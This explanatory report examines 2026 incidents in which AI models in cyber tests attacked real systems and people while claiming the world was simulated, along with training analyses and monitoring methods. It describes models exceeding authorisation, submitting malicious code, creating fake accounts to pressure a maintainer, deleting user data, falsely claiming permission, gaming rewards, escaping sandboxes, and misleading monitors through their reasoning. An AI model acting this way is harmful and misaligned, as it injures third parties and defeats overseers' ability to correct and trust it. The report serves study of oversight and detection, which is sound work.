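The internal research model, which is about as capable as Mythos 5, investigated more seriously whether the internet was real. When its target disappeared, it used roughly 50,000 tokens to test this. The security certificates were genuine, but a well-known public file store was missing and some replies came back implausibly fast. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet.

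Fresh copies of this model judged that 66% of the evidence from this period pointed to the real internet. The agent had judged that 31% did, that 38% pointed to a simulation and that 24% was ambiguous, and had taken no position on the rest. This comparison is more convincing than the one for Mythos 5 because here the agent was trying to answer the same question as the copies. When Anthropic replayed the deliberation, the model concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time, so the original error was not bad luck. Unlike Mythos 5, it readily admitted bias when asked afterwards. It conceded at least some bias in every answer, and in 28% of answers it changed its mind and decided that the internet was real.

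It then scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into a neighbouring system, which it took for another competitor's target. Later it found the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped. The July report treated this as an encouraging sign. In replays from the same point, though, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real, it always backed off.

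The pressure to finish the task seems to have mattered a lot. In one experiment, the instructions offered a command for ending the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model then gave up every time within four turns of finding its target dead. When replayed from the later point where it was weighing whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in 40% of replays. When the model didn't have this command, unambiguous evidence that the systems were real led it to leave them alone, but it always began searching for other targets that might be simulated. An agent that has to find a simulated target will probably come to believe it has found one, even if none exists.

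Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. While looking for its fictional company, it found a real one with almost the same name. It downloaded user data and deleted a user's account, even though it had described the site and the users as real in its reasoning. When questioned afterward, it said the company was real in 89% of its answers and claimed permission to enter the system in 75%. When asked who had given that permission, it conceded every time that nobody had.

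Resampling showed that Opus 4.7's behavior depended on permission. It acted against the company in about 69% of unmodified replays and 67% of replays with an added record showing that the business was years old. A banner stating that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read pages and data. A direct note from the operator reduced it to zero. The model was wrong about its authority, and it asked whether it had any in only 1.5% of replays.

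The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to quit. The quit command was broken, and the model tried seven more times during the run. It never called its environment a simulation. In about 87% of its reasoning steps, it described the attacks as aimed at parts of the exercise, and in 1% it raised the possibility that they were hitting an unrelated third party. Anthropic has studied this run in less depth and considers it less worrying, largely because the model tried to stop.

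### A second incident, and an independent investigation

All of these tests come from the company that made the models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, saw similar behaviour in late July 2026 in its own capture-the-flag tests, where it had deliberately allowed internet access. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and most of them from one sustained effort by a single agent.

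In that effort, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, by Kumari, reports that the model began the GitHub attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point in the transcript.

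This time, the model accepted that the internet was real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes its reasoning that "GitHub is genuinely real" and that the year was probably 2026. But it apparently concluded that the developers were part of the test. In later simulations by Anthropic, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of the runs in which it did something severely harmful. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people were bots or actors. It never did severe harm while describing both as real. Those runs were simulated, so the model was partly right, but the result suggests that it can accept that the infrastructure is real and still hold a belief about the people that permits the attack.

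Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reported AISI's own study of the GitHub attack. They started from the automatically generated compaction summary that the model would have read just before submitting the code. The summary used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and things, which shows that compaction can carry a false belief forward. The researchers replaced these words with neutral ones, then made up to 16 further edits suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They resumed the task 25 times at each of several levels of editing, with simulated tool outputs so that nobody could be harmed.

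Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three runs out of 25. They counted preparing an attack as continuing, so some of these runs may not have included an attempt. But when they gave the model the same summary and only asked about the situation, about four edits were enough for it to answer more than half the time that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person.

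This is a cleaner comparison than the one with fresh copies, because the information is identical and only the activity differs. It also offers a clue to how the two can differ. For the runs with all 16 edits, Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. As the work went on, it answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, although no evidence supported this. The model seems to have rebuilt the false belief as it worked.

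Its arguments were often poor. The most common, which appeared in 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, was that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but many human programmers keep such a file. In 12% of answers, it again cited the year 2026 as a sign of fakery. In 17%, it argued that no real exercise would authorise an attack on a stranger, so the stranger had to be part of the exercise. That argument assumes the attack was authorised, which is what it needed to show.

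Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of invalid argument, all favouring simulation. They take this as evidence of "motivated reasoning", their term for what Anthropic calls biased reasoning. But the maintainer really was human, and bad arguments for a true conclusion may be easier to overlook. A model that believes the truth also has less need of bad arguments. The test could be repeated with a target that really is simulated and that the model has to leave alone to finish its task. This would show whether the errors serve the model's interests or just favour simulation.

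Other models, including some from OpenAI, showed the same mismatch, though generally less than Mythos 5 did. When researchers gave them the same summary and asked about the attack, the models said it would harm a real person, but they often continued it when allowed to carry on with the task. The study covers only cybersecurity tests, but The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* quotes Anthropic's view that the underlying failures "are not necessarily specific to cyber incidents".

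### Why Anthropic changed its account

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It said the instructions had led the models to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. In September, it withdrew that judgement and described the behaviour as misaligned. It said the models had reasoned in a biased way and had been reckless, meaning they were willing to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

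The main reason was that the first account had relied on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Anthropic now says that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis, and that it was hurrying to disclose the incidents. Researchers have since questioned the models, replayed the runs and looked at activations. The July report had noted that the newest of the three models stopped once it recognised a real target, and said that this fitted a pattern of more advanced models responding better. The 5.5% result weakens that hopeful comparison because it suggests that the original run was lucky.

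The configuration mistake that Anthropic first blamed explains how Mythos 5 could reach PyPI, but not why it took the correct date as proof that the world was fake.

The July interpretation also had political consequences. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticised Anthropic for a letter telling Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later backed away from the letter. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, reprints the criticism and a long reply from Dario Amodei, who agreed that the letter could have been handled better. The letter's claim is narrower than it looks, because a model can behave recklessly without any goal beyond its task. Anthropic's September report found no such goal either. But a reader in Congress could easily have taken the letter to mean that nothing was wrong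 with the model.

Two other investigations may add to this. Irregular told Axios in July that it was conducting its own (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, is examining all four of Anthropic's incidents. Its agreement initially ran for eight weeks and gives it broad access to transcripts and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. METR does not appear to have published its conclusions about these incidents yet. Its November report on how Anthropic uses AI in its own research is separate, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

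METR's general proposals indicate what its investigation might add. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. It also wants them to ask how an agent's reasoning changed during an incident and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. Anthropic's replays partly answer the first question but provide little evidence on the second.

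### Sincere belief, rationalisation or indifference

Mythos 5 might have sincerely believed that it was in a simulation. It might have chosen to continue for other reasons and used the simulation as a justification. Or it might not have cared much whether the internet was real. All three explanations are consistent with the attack, but they call for different remedies, because better evidence that the internet is real helps only if the system would act differently once it believed that.

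Some of Mythos 5's actions make most sense if it sincerely believed the internet was simulated. It entered a standard test card number on a real payment page, and it considered looking for a button that would simulate a payment. Both are sensible only in a simulation, so an agent that knew the internet was real and just wanted an excuse would have had no reason to bother with either. Anthropic also found no sign that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest. And when the evidence was unambiguous, it gave up its route to PyPI, as a mistaken but well-meaning agent should.

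A sincere mistake doesn't explain the replays at action 67. If Mythos 5 attacked only because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made attacks less common. Yet it attacked just as often, even though it became about eight times as likely to say that the target might be real. Rationalisation better explains both this result and the model's withdrawal of its admissions under questioning. It also fits the model's varied stories across the incidents, such as that the internet was a replica, that the victims were actors, or that the company had agreed to take part. These stories have little in common except that each allowed the model to continue. Analyses of activations weakly support the same explanation.

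Some evidence suggests that Mythos 5 was indifferent to whether the internet was real. Five times in the transcript, it met signs of the real internet and remarked that its next step would work either way. It never systematically tested whether the internet was real, although the internal research model showed that such tests were possible. But it made none of the five remarks while considering a harmful action. It also did not ignore the unambiguous line, and it looked for a simulated substitute, which a fully indifferent agent would not have done. The best evidence for indifference is AISI's runs that continued despite "DO NOT ATTACK", but there were only three of them.

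A mixture of these explanations fits the results better than any one of them. Mythos 5 behaved as if it could continue unless it was certain that the target was real. Under that rule, evidence that the target is probably real changes what the model says but not what it does, and only a flat statement that the target is real stops it. The rule is reckless even for an agent whose beliefs are sincere, just as it would be reckless for someone to fire a gun at a stranger while thinking there is a 5% chance that it is loaded.

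Mythos 5 may also have moved from rationalisation towards delusion during the run. Near the start, it could still see that it might do real harm and went ahead anyway, which looks like rationalisation. By the time it published the package, it almost never acknowledged that possibility. It was then relying on a false belief that its own copies could have recognised as doubtful, which is close to a delusion in the working sense. It probably did not hold the belief very firmly, since a single compaction brought back many of its admissions of possible harm. AISI's turn-by-turn questions suggest that the same change can happen within 50 turns.

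Anthropic says its own researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and how much weight its account of its reasoning deserves. More experiments could narrow the disagreement. The unambiguous line stopped the original plan at actions 58 and 67, before the belief was firm, but nobody has reported trying it just before the package went out. If Mythos 5 dismissed the line at that point, the case for delusion would be much stronger. Researchers could also have the model bet on something that depends on whether the internet is real but doesn't affect whether the model may continue, such as whether a stranger's website will be updated with tomorrow's news. If the model was only making excuses, it should bet that the internet is real.

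## Training records and comparisons between models

Anthropic searched its training records for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single cause. The records do show its models making milder excuses of the same kind during training, and they suggest several ways training could lead a model to believe whatever is convenient.

Reinforcement learning takes place in environments, each consisting of a task, the tools for attempting it, and a program that scores the result. For example, the task might be to repair broken software, and the score might depend on hidden tests. Each attempt is called an episode.

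### Excuses in the training records

Anthropic had a language model look for episodes in which the model being trained recognised a constraint, argued its way to a convenient conclusion, and then acted against the constraint. It did this for five models, from Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5.1, at early, middle and late stages of training. Between 1.7% and 4.1% of episodes fitted the description. Mythos 5's excuses mostly took six forms:

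| Form | Share of flagged episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody will check | 42.1% | Breaking a rule about how to edit a file because only the final file counts |
| Excuse to give up | 18.6% | Calling a task infeasible, reconsidering, then declaring it impossible |
| Guessing the answer key | 15.5% | Working out that the answer is 7 but giving 6, because the key probably says 6 |
| Loophole | 12.7% | Taking a shortcut that fits the letter of the rules |
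| Explaining away a failure | 10.5% | Dismissing a failed test as an unrelated glitch without knowing why it failed |
| "This isn't real" | 0.5% | Making up a card's security details because the website is simulated |

Most of these behaviors are not delusions. A model that breaks a rule because nobody will check may be right that nobody will check, and a model that works out 7 but answers 6 is giving an answer it does not believe. Explaining away a failed test is the closest to delusion, because the model dismisses evidence that its work is wrong. This happened in roughly two to four of every thousand Mythos 5 episodes.

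Excuses became less common during training in Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 and stayed about level in the other three models. They should have become more common if training rewarded them, so Anthropic concludes that its environments do not directly encourage biased reasoning. However, we would also expect a level rate if some environments rewarded excuses and others punished them. It is also unclear whether the mild excuses have much to do with the severe ones. Late in training, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 made mild excuses slightly more often than Mythos 5 did, but both show much less biased reasoning in tests.

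The search also could not find excuses that the models didn't write down. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic accidentally trained on the chain of thought in a fraction of its training runs. Anthropic works hard to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide its actual reasoning. If any of the five models had learned to hide its reasoning, the search would have undercounted its excuses.

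### Learning to assume a simulation

Anthropic ran a separate search for episodes in which a model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour by saying its surroundings were simulated. This happened in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's episodes. Most of these episodes were tasks in which the model operates a website or program through its graphical interface. Some of the tasks were faulty and the intended solution was unavailable, so the model tried other things, such as making up data, guessing large numbers of passwords and resetting other people's accounts. In one episode, it had to buy a ticket but had no card of its own, so it used a colleague's. It noted that this might be financial misuse, then decided it was acceptable in a sandbox.

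The model was right that the websites were simulated. But many training environments are simulations, and Anthropic suspects that its models may have learned from this to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

A model that still uses the odds from its training could mistake the real internet for a simulation, even if it weighs the evidence correctly. Suppose 99 of every 100 training environments are simulated, and the model then sees something 20 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a simulation fall from 99:1 to about 5:1, so "simulated" is still the better guess. But if only one in 100 of the tasks people give the model after training is simulated, the same evidence should raise the odds that the internet is real to about 2,000:1.

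Training also does little to discourage the model's assumption. The colleague whose card it used does not exist, so cannot complain. Unless the scoring program penalises using the card, the episode earns the same score whether or not the model would take a real colleague's interests into account.

This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show why Mythos 5 behaved worse than other models that also trained in simulations. Early in its training, Mythos 5 excused bad behaviour as simulated in 0.65% of the screen-based tasks that Anthropic checked. By the end, the rate had fallen to 0.14%, lower than the 0.21% for Opus 5, which later did much better in tests. Believing that a task is simulated also doesn't justify the behaviour by itself. A model could think that a website is probably fake and still refuse to use someone else's card on it, in case the website is real.

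### Rewards that favour convenient conclusions

In some training environments, a model can complete the task and earn reward only by breaking rules. During Mythos 5.1's training, for instance, some tasks began with a login screen but gave the model no password. Models could make progress by guessing common passwords or creating new access keys. When Anthropic tested its released models on similar tasks in other environments, all of them tried to guess the login details every time. Anthropic then audited its computer-use environments and found that about half encouraged cheating or made it possible. It has removed these from future training until it can improve them.

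The problem extended beyond computer use. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped making changes to its environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for faults, including broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. To test the effects of such faults, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward function. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. This is good evidence that faulty environments can make a model reckless, but it doesn't show that they cause delusion, because a model can cheat without believing anything false.

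In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) examined the link between rewards and reasoning more directly, in a small experiment. They used reinforcement learning to give Llama 3 8B a preference, then gave it instructions that contradicted that preference. In one case, they rewarded the model for recommending a smaller benefit now over a larger one later, then gave it a list of principles that favoured long-term benefit. In another, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests, then told it to consider the risks.

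The rewards depended on the model's answer and its format, not on the quality of its reasons. But as training went on, the model increasingly misread or played down the principles to justify breaking them. For example, it argued against waiting for a larger benefit because "I may not even need it in a year". This also happened when Howe and Carroll trained the model to be cautious and then instructed it to take risks. The excuses therefore seem to come from the conflict between training and instructions, whatever the subject.

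Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated how motivated the reasoning was from 1 to 5. One of the researchers independently rated 50 answers, and 46 scores were within one point of Gemini's. But the experiment has other weaknesses. Howe and Carroll tested one small model and ran each experiment once, and all the training data conflicted with the later instructions, which is unlikely in a real product. Their main prompt also asked the model for its preferred answer before it went through the principles, which encourages it to make excuses for that answer. With a stricter prompt, the model followed the principles more often, but its reasoning still usually became more motivated with training.

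Mythos 5 may have faced a similar conflict during its attack. Its training rewarded finishing tasks, but it had also learned that attacking real systems is wrong. Deciding that the internet was simulated removed the conflict. The analogy is imperfect because Howe and Carroll's model distorted principles, while Mythos 5 misread evidence about the world. Howe and Carroll also point out that a model could believe its distorted reasoning, but their experiment doesn't show whether their model did.

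A simpler flaw in scoring can encourage overconfidence without any conflict. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that most tests reward guessing. If a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average. Guessing is therefore always at least as good as admitting ignorance. They propose choosing a confidence threshold, t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A guess is then worth

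p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points, so the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

An agent may later read its own wrong guess as an established fact, as in the example of the paper by "Maxwell", though the guess itself isn't a delusion. Newer models are not always more cautious about guessing. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5, gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and scored about the same overall.

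Rewarding caution can also have unwanted effects. In February 2026, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview was exploiting a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. The company undid three days of training, partly for this reason.

### The training tasks Anthropic left out

Anthropic also uses alignment environments to teach a model appropriate limits. One kind makes an ordinary task impossible for a legitimate reason, then rewards the model only for accepting failure. When Anthropic trained Mythos 5, it had early versions of a few of these but was unsure of their quality. Weak evidence suggested they made the model lazy.

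Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with these environments and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released that version and, at the time, rated its level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out the environments was a mistake and probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusual misalignment.

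The two versions also differed because the released one had lost reward for asking unnecessary questions. Anthropic later ran a more informative experiment. It took a copy of the model saved midway through reinforcement learning and continued training it with a wider range of alignment environments. It then tested this new branch, the saved copy and the final Mythos 5 on scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning. Another model scored their reasoning from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The saved copy averaged about 5.2, the final Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the new branch about 2.8. Further training reduced biased reasoning in both cases, but by about twice as much with the wider range of alignment environments.

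This is the best evidence so far that training can reduce biased reasoning, because the two branches share much of their history. It is less clear what the new branch learned. If it learned to stop when a task is impossible, it no longer needs to justify continuing, so it might be just as bad at judging whether the internet is real but make the mistake less often. Anthropic could test this by asking both branches to classify the same evidence when neither answer would let them continue.

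### Whether greater capability protects

More capable models might be better grounded because training discourages false beliefs that lead to failure. An agent that misreads an error message, for example, will probably fail its task, and training makes that mistake less likely next time. More capable models also know more and have more ways to check their beliefs. Some evidence supports this expectation. In Anthropic's behavioural tests, Mythos 5.1 misrepresented the contents of files and messages less often than earlier models did, and made fewer false claims to have finished a task. On a shared set of training environments, Opus 4.6's final report clearly contradicted its actions in 0.59% of episodes, compared with 0.18% for Mythos 5.1.

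Training environments can easily check whether a model has finished a task, but they don't check all of its beliefs. A model can succeed at thousands of simulated tasks without finding out whether it could recognise a real victim. The theorem about dogmatic agents covers an extreme case, in which even an agent with unlimited intelligence cannot correct a belief it never tests.

Better reasoning can also help a model justify false conclusions. The internal research model in the 2026 incidents ran technical tests on the internet and still concluded that it was in a sealed replica. A weaker model might not have been able to run the tests or come up with the replica explanation. More capable models also find more ways to cheat. Anthropic missed some of the faults in its computer-use environments because it had checked the environments with older models that couldn't find the cheats.

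Comparisons between models give each side some support. Anthropic ran eleven of its models, going back to the Claude 4 generation, five times each on 12 scenarios, such as one that tempts a model to publish a malicious package. Most of the older models had average biased-reasoning scores of about 5 or 6. It also measured how often models did something severely harmful in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, and how often they tried to break out of a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) during ordinary coding work. These are the results for six of the models:

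| Model | Mean biased-reasoning score (1 is best) | Runs with severe harm in the simulated incident | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | About 5–6 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | About 4.6 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | About 4.6 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | About 4 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 1.7 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1.6 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 is the most capable of these models and has the lowest biased-reasoning score, so greater capability does not have to make biased reasoning worse. But scores did not improve with every new model, since Mythos 5 did worse than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, which averaged about 2.4. The scores are also a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. Mythos 5 scored slightly better than Opus 4.6 but did severe harm about four times as often.

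Differences in training probably matter more than differences in capability. The two branches of Mythos 5 differed by 1.3 points even though they started from the same saved copy. The internal research model is about as capable as Mythos 5, but it readily admitted its bias when asked and Mythos 5 did not.

Anthropic ran each model 150 times with an automated auditor that actively tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the severe-harm rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment. More importantly, a model that called the environment simulated was right. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only when they said this. They behaved better than Mythos 5 but correctly called the environment simulated less often. They also did less harm than Mythos 5 when they did think it was simulated.

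The lower rates are therefore evidence that the newer models are safer, but not that they are better grounded, because the models may have become less willing to call anything simulated. A test of grounding would check whether a model can tell recordings of real systems from simulated ones when the two are mixed.

When Anthropic replayed the real incidents with other models, the newer ones did not always do better. Mythos 5 declined to continue in about 23% of replays from the point where it committed to publishing its package, while Opus 5 declined every time. But at the point where the internal research model turned to its neighbours' systems, Opus 5 almost never declined, while the older Opus 4.6 declined about 85% of the time.

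Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Most of the tasks were impossible without leaving the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used files or login details from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 had never tried to leave its sandbox in the September test, so results from one test can't be assumed to hold in another.

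Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested. The exception was Fable 5.2, which is the same model with stricter safeguards. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that this suspicion appeared to shape a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema criticises Anthropic for saying little about whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse. Without that information, we can't tell how much of the drop to 3.1% would carry over to real work.

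### Longer tasks and unchecked claims

Capable models take on longer tasks, which may bring different kinds of error. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) separates a model's errors into bias, which recurs on every attempt at a task, and variance, which changes between attempts. It calls the share of error due to variance "incoherence". The longer models spent reasoning or acting, the more incoherent their errors became. Larger models were more consistent on easy tasks but not on hard ones.

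If the errors models make on long tasks mainly vary from run to run, comparing several copies of a model should expose many of them. Such an error can still persist throughout a single run. For example, one copy might decide by chance that the internet is simulated and act on that belief for hours, while another copy decides that it is real.

Some errors also come mostly from bias. When Anthropic replayed the internal research model's deliberation, the model wrongly concluded in 75% of the replays that it was in a simulation. If we score a wrong conclusion as 1 and a right one as 0, the average squared error is 0.75. Bias accounts for 0.75², or about 0.56, of this, and variance accounts for the other 0.19. Variance, the incoherent part of the error, is therefore only a quarter of the total, and a majority vote among copies would usually give the wrong answer.

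Another convenient conclusion a model can reach during a long research project is that its ideas are new. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that, in biology exercises, Mythos 5.2 overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work.

The model may have believed that these ideas were new, or it may have learned that impressive claims earn higher scores. Researchers could test this by asking it to sort its ideas into new ones and minor variations, and deducting points for each mistake. A model that had only been exaggerating should then label fewer ideas as new, while one that believed its claims should repeat them.

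## Detecting false beliefs from behaviour and transcripts

Overseers can look for a false belief by questioning the agent, comparing its judgement with that of other copies of the model, or examining what it writes and does. All of these methods can fail if the agent's explanation influences the overseers' conclusion.

### Orientation checks

Doctors check whether a patient is oriented by asking who they are, where they are and what the date is. An overseer could regularly ask an agent for the date, its identity, its task, and whether its surroundings are real. The overseer can add these questions to a copy of the transcript and then discard the copy, so that they don't affect the run. Anthropic used this method after the 2026 incidents, but an overseer could also use it while an agent is working.

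An orientation check would have caught the shop agent Claudius, which promised to wear a blazer, and the versions of Gemini that had the wrong year, because the overseer knows the right answers in those cases. Answers about whether the surroundings are real are harder to mark. While Mythos 5 was attacking real systems, Anthropic also thought the test was sealed off from the internet, so an overseer would probably have marked "this is a simulation" as correct.

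The wording of the question also matters, as Mythos 5's varying answers showed. Asking a model what a belief is based on can reveal more than asking about the belief itself. This question led Opus 4.7 to drop its claim to have permission, although Mythos 5 tended to become more certain when challenged. Using the same wording every time at least lets an overseer see when the answers change.

### Calibration and consistency tests

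An agent is well calibrated if the things it calls 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. To test this, an overseer has the agent record forecasts before it sees the results. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of

(p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a shop agent is 95% sure that each of 20 deliveries has arrived, but only 10 have. Its score is ½ × 0.05² + ½ × 0.95², or about 0.45. It would have scored 0.25 by saying 50% every time.

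Calibration tests need many forecasts with known results, so they could expose an agent that keeps misjudging deliveries, but not one that makes a single large mistake, such as deciding that the internet is simulated. They also miss false beliefs that lead to the same predictions as true ones, like those of the dogmatic agent.

Consistency tests don't need known results. One of them follows from the laws of probability. Suppose an agent is about to check a website's security certificate, which will turn out to be valid or invalid. Its present belief must equal the average of the beliefs it would hold after each result, weighted by how likely it thinks each result is:

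P(simulated) = P(simulated | valid) × P(valid) + P(simulated | invalid) × P(invalid)

If a valid certificate would make the agent more confident that it is in a simulation, an invalid one should make it less confident. An overseer could add each result to a separate copy of the transcript and ask the agent how likely it is that it is in a simulation. If the agent's confidence rises in both copies, it is treating any result as support. Anthropic's replays of Mythos 5 at action 67 resemble this test, and the model's statements moved in the right directions. But the model failed a simpler test when it lowered its estimate of the probability that the target was real, even though it had learned nothing new.

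Hypothetical questions can help an overseer find the belief that most needs checking. Anthropic asked the internal research model whether it would take its next step if it knew for certain that the target was real. In 225 of 300 answers, the model said it would not. It continued with the task anyway in 210 of those, usually after arguing that its targets were simulated or narrowing what it would do. By the model's own account, whether it would take the next step usually depended on whether the target was simulated.

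An agent's answers can also be consistent and all wrong. The early version of Opus 4.6 always claimed that it was authorised to enter the systems it was attacking. It said they were built for the exercise in 79% of its answers and that they were real systems taking part in the exercise in the other 21%. The systems were in fact unrelated to the exercise, but it never said so. Consistency tests are therefore better at exposing excuses than sincere delusions.

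### Comparison with a fresh copy as a routine check

Anthropic compared Mythos 5's judgement with that of fresh copies only after the damage was done. An overseer could make the same comparison during a run:

1. Collect the agent's instructions and the tool outputs since the last check. Leave out its reasoning, its notes and any summaries it wrote.
2. Give this material to several fresh copies of the model and ask the question that matters, such as whether the systems are real.
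3. Ask the working agent the same question in a copy of its transcript.
4. If the answers differ by more than a set amount, pause the agent and alert a person.

An agent's work should be reviewed in a new conversation, not just by asking the agent to check what it has done. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) had ten models rate the same actions in different formats. In one test, a model wrote software patches and rated whether they were correct. When a patch appeared in a new conversation as something the user had supplied, the model rated a working patch above a faulty one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated a patch it had written in its previous reply, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in the same reply.

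Some individual ratings changed much more. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own earlier action. Letting models reason more did not consistently help. Telling a model that it had written something had little effect, so the layout of the conversation matters more than a statement of who wrote the text.

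The cost of the check depends on how much the copies read. Suppose a run has 1,881 actions, like Mythos 5's, and each action produces 1,000 tokens of output. Five copies reading all of it would process about 9.4 million tokens. The agent rereads its context before every action, so with an average context of 100,000 tokens, it would process about 188 million. On these assumptions, the check adds 5% to the tokens processed. It would probably add more than 5% to the bill, because providers often charge less for text that a model has recently processed, such as the context the agent rereads.

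An overseer could save most of this by using one copy for routine checks and bringing in the other four only when that copy disagrees with the agent. The overseer could also run the check only before actions that are hard to undo, such as publishing a package. Some alerts will still be false, because copies that see only recent outputs may lack a fact the agent learned hours earlier.

### How monitors performed on the 2026 incidents

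Anthropic tested two kinds of monitor on the transcripts of the three main incidents. The offline monitor reads transcripts after the fact, using Claude Opus 4.8 to flag sabotage and reckless behaviour, and then applies a second filter. The other is the auto-mode classifier in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. This classifier can deny an action before it happens, but Anthropic doesn't use it in cybersecurity tests because it would block too much.

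| Model | Offline monitor, with the model's reasoning | Offline monitor, without it | Actions auto mode would have denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% | 66% |
| Internal research model | Flagged the run because the model described the harm | Flagged nothing | 7% |
| Opus 4.7 | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Not reported | 55% |

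Hiding the reasoning helped with Mythos 5, whose account had persuaded the offline monitor. But the internal research model's actions did not look harmful by themselves, and the monitor flagged them only because the model eventually noticed the harm and wrote about it. A good design would therefore judge the actions and evidence first without the agent's account, then read the account in a second pass. An alert from either pass should trigger a closer look, so that a persuasive account cannot cancel out an alarming action.

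Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the auto-mode classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own text or the results of its tools. This prevents the agent from persuading it to make a bad decision. In tests, adding the omitted text made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. A version given only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

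The classifier can stop a deluded agent without working out what the agent believes, but the agent may try again. In a small number of replays, Mythos 5 often attempted a similar action after a denial, and the classifier blocked that too. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company. The classifier did badly on the internal research model, perhaps because the attack resembled normal capture-the-flag activity, which the classifier was instructed not to block.

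How much the classifier misses depends heavily on the test. It let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test in which it let through 115 of 142 such actions (81%). That test varied how clearly users expressed their requests, and unclear requests are a known weakness of the classifier. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

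### When the monitor shares the false belief

A monitor that does not read the agent's reasoning can still share the agent's mistake if the developer wrote that mistake into the task, as with the false statement in the 2026 tests that there was no internet access.

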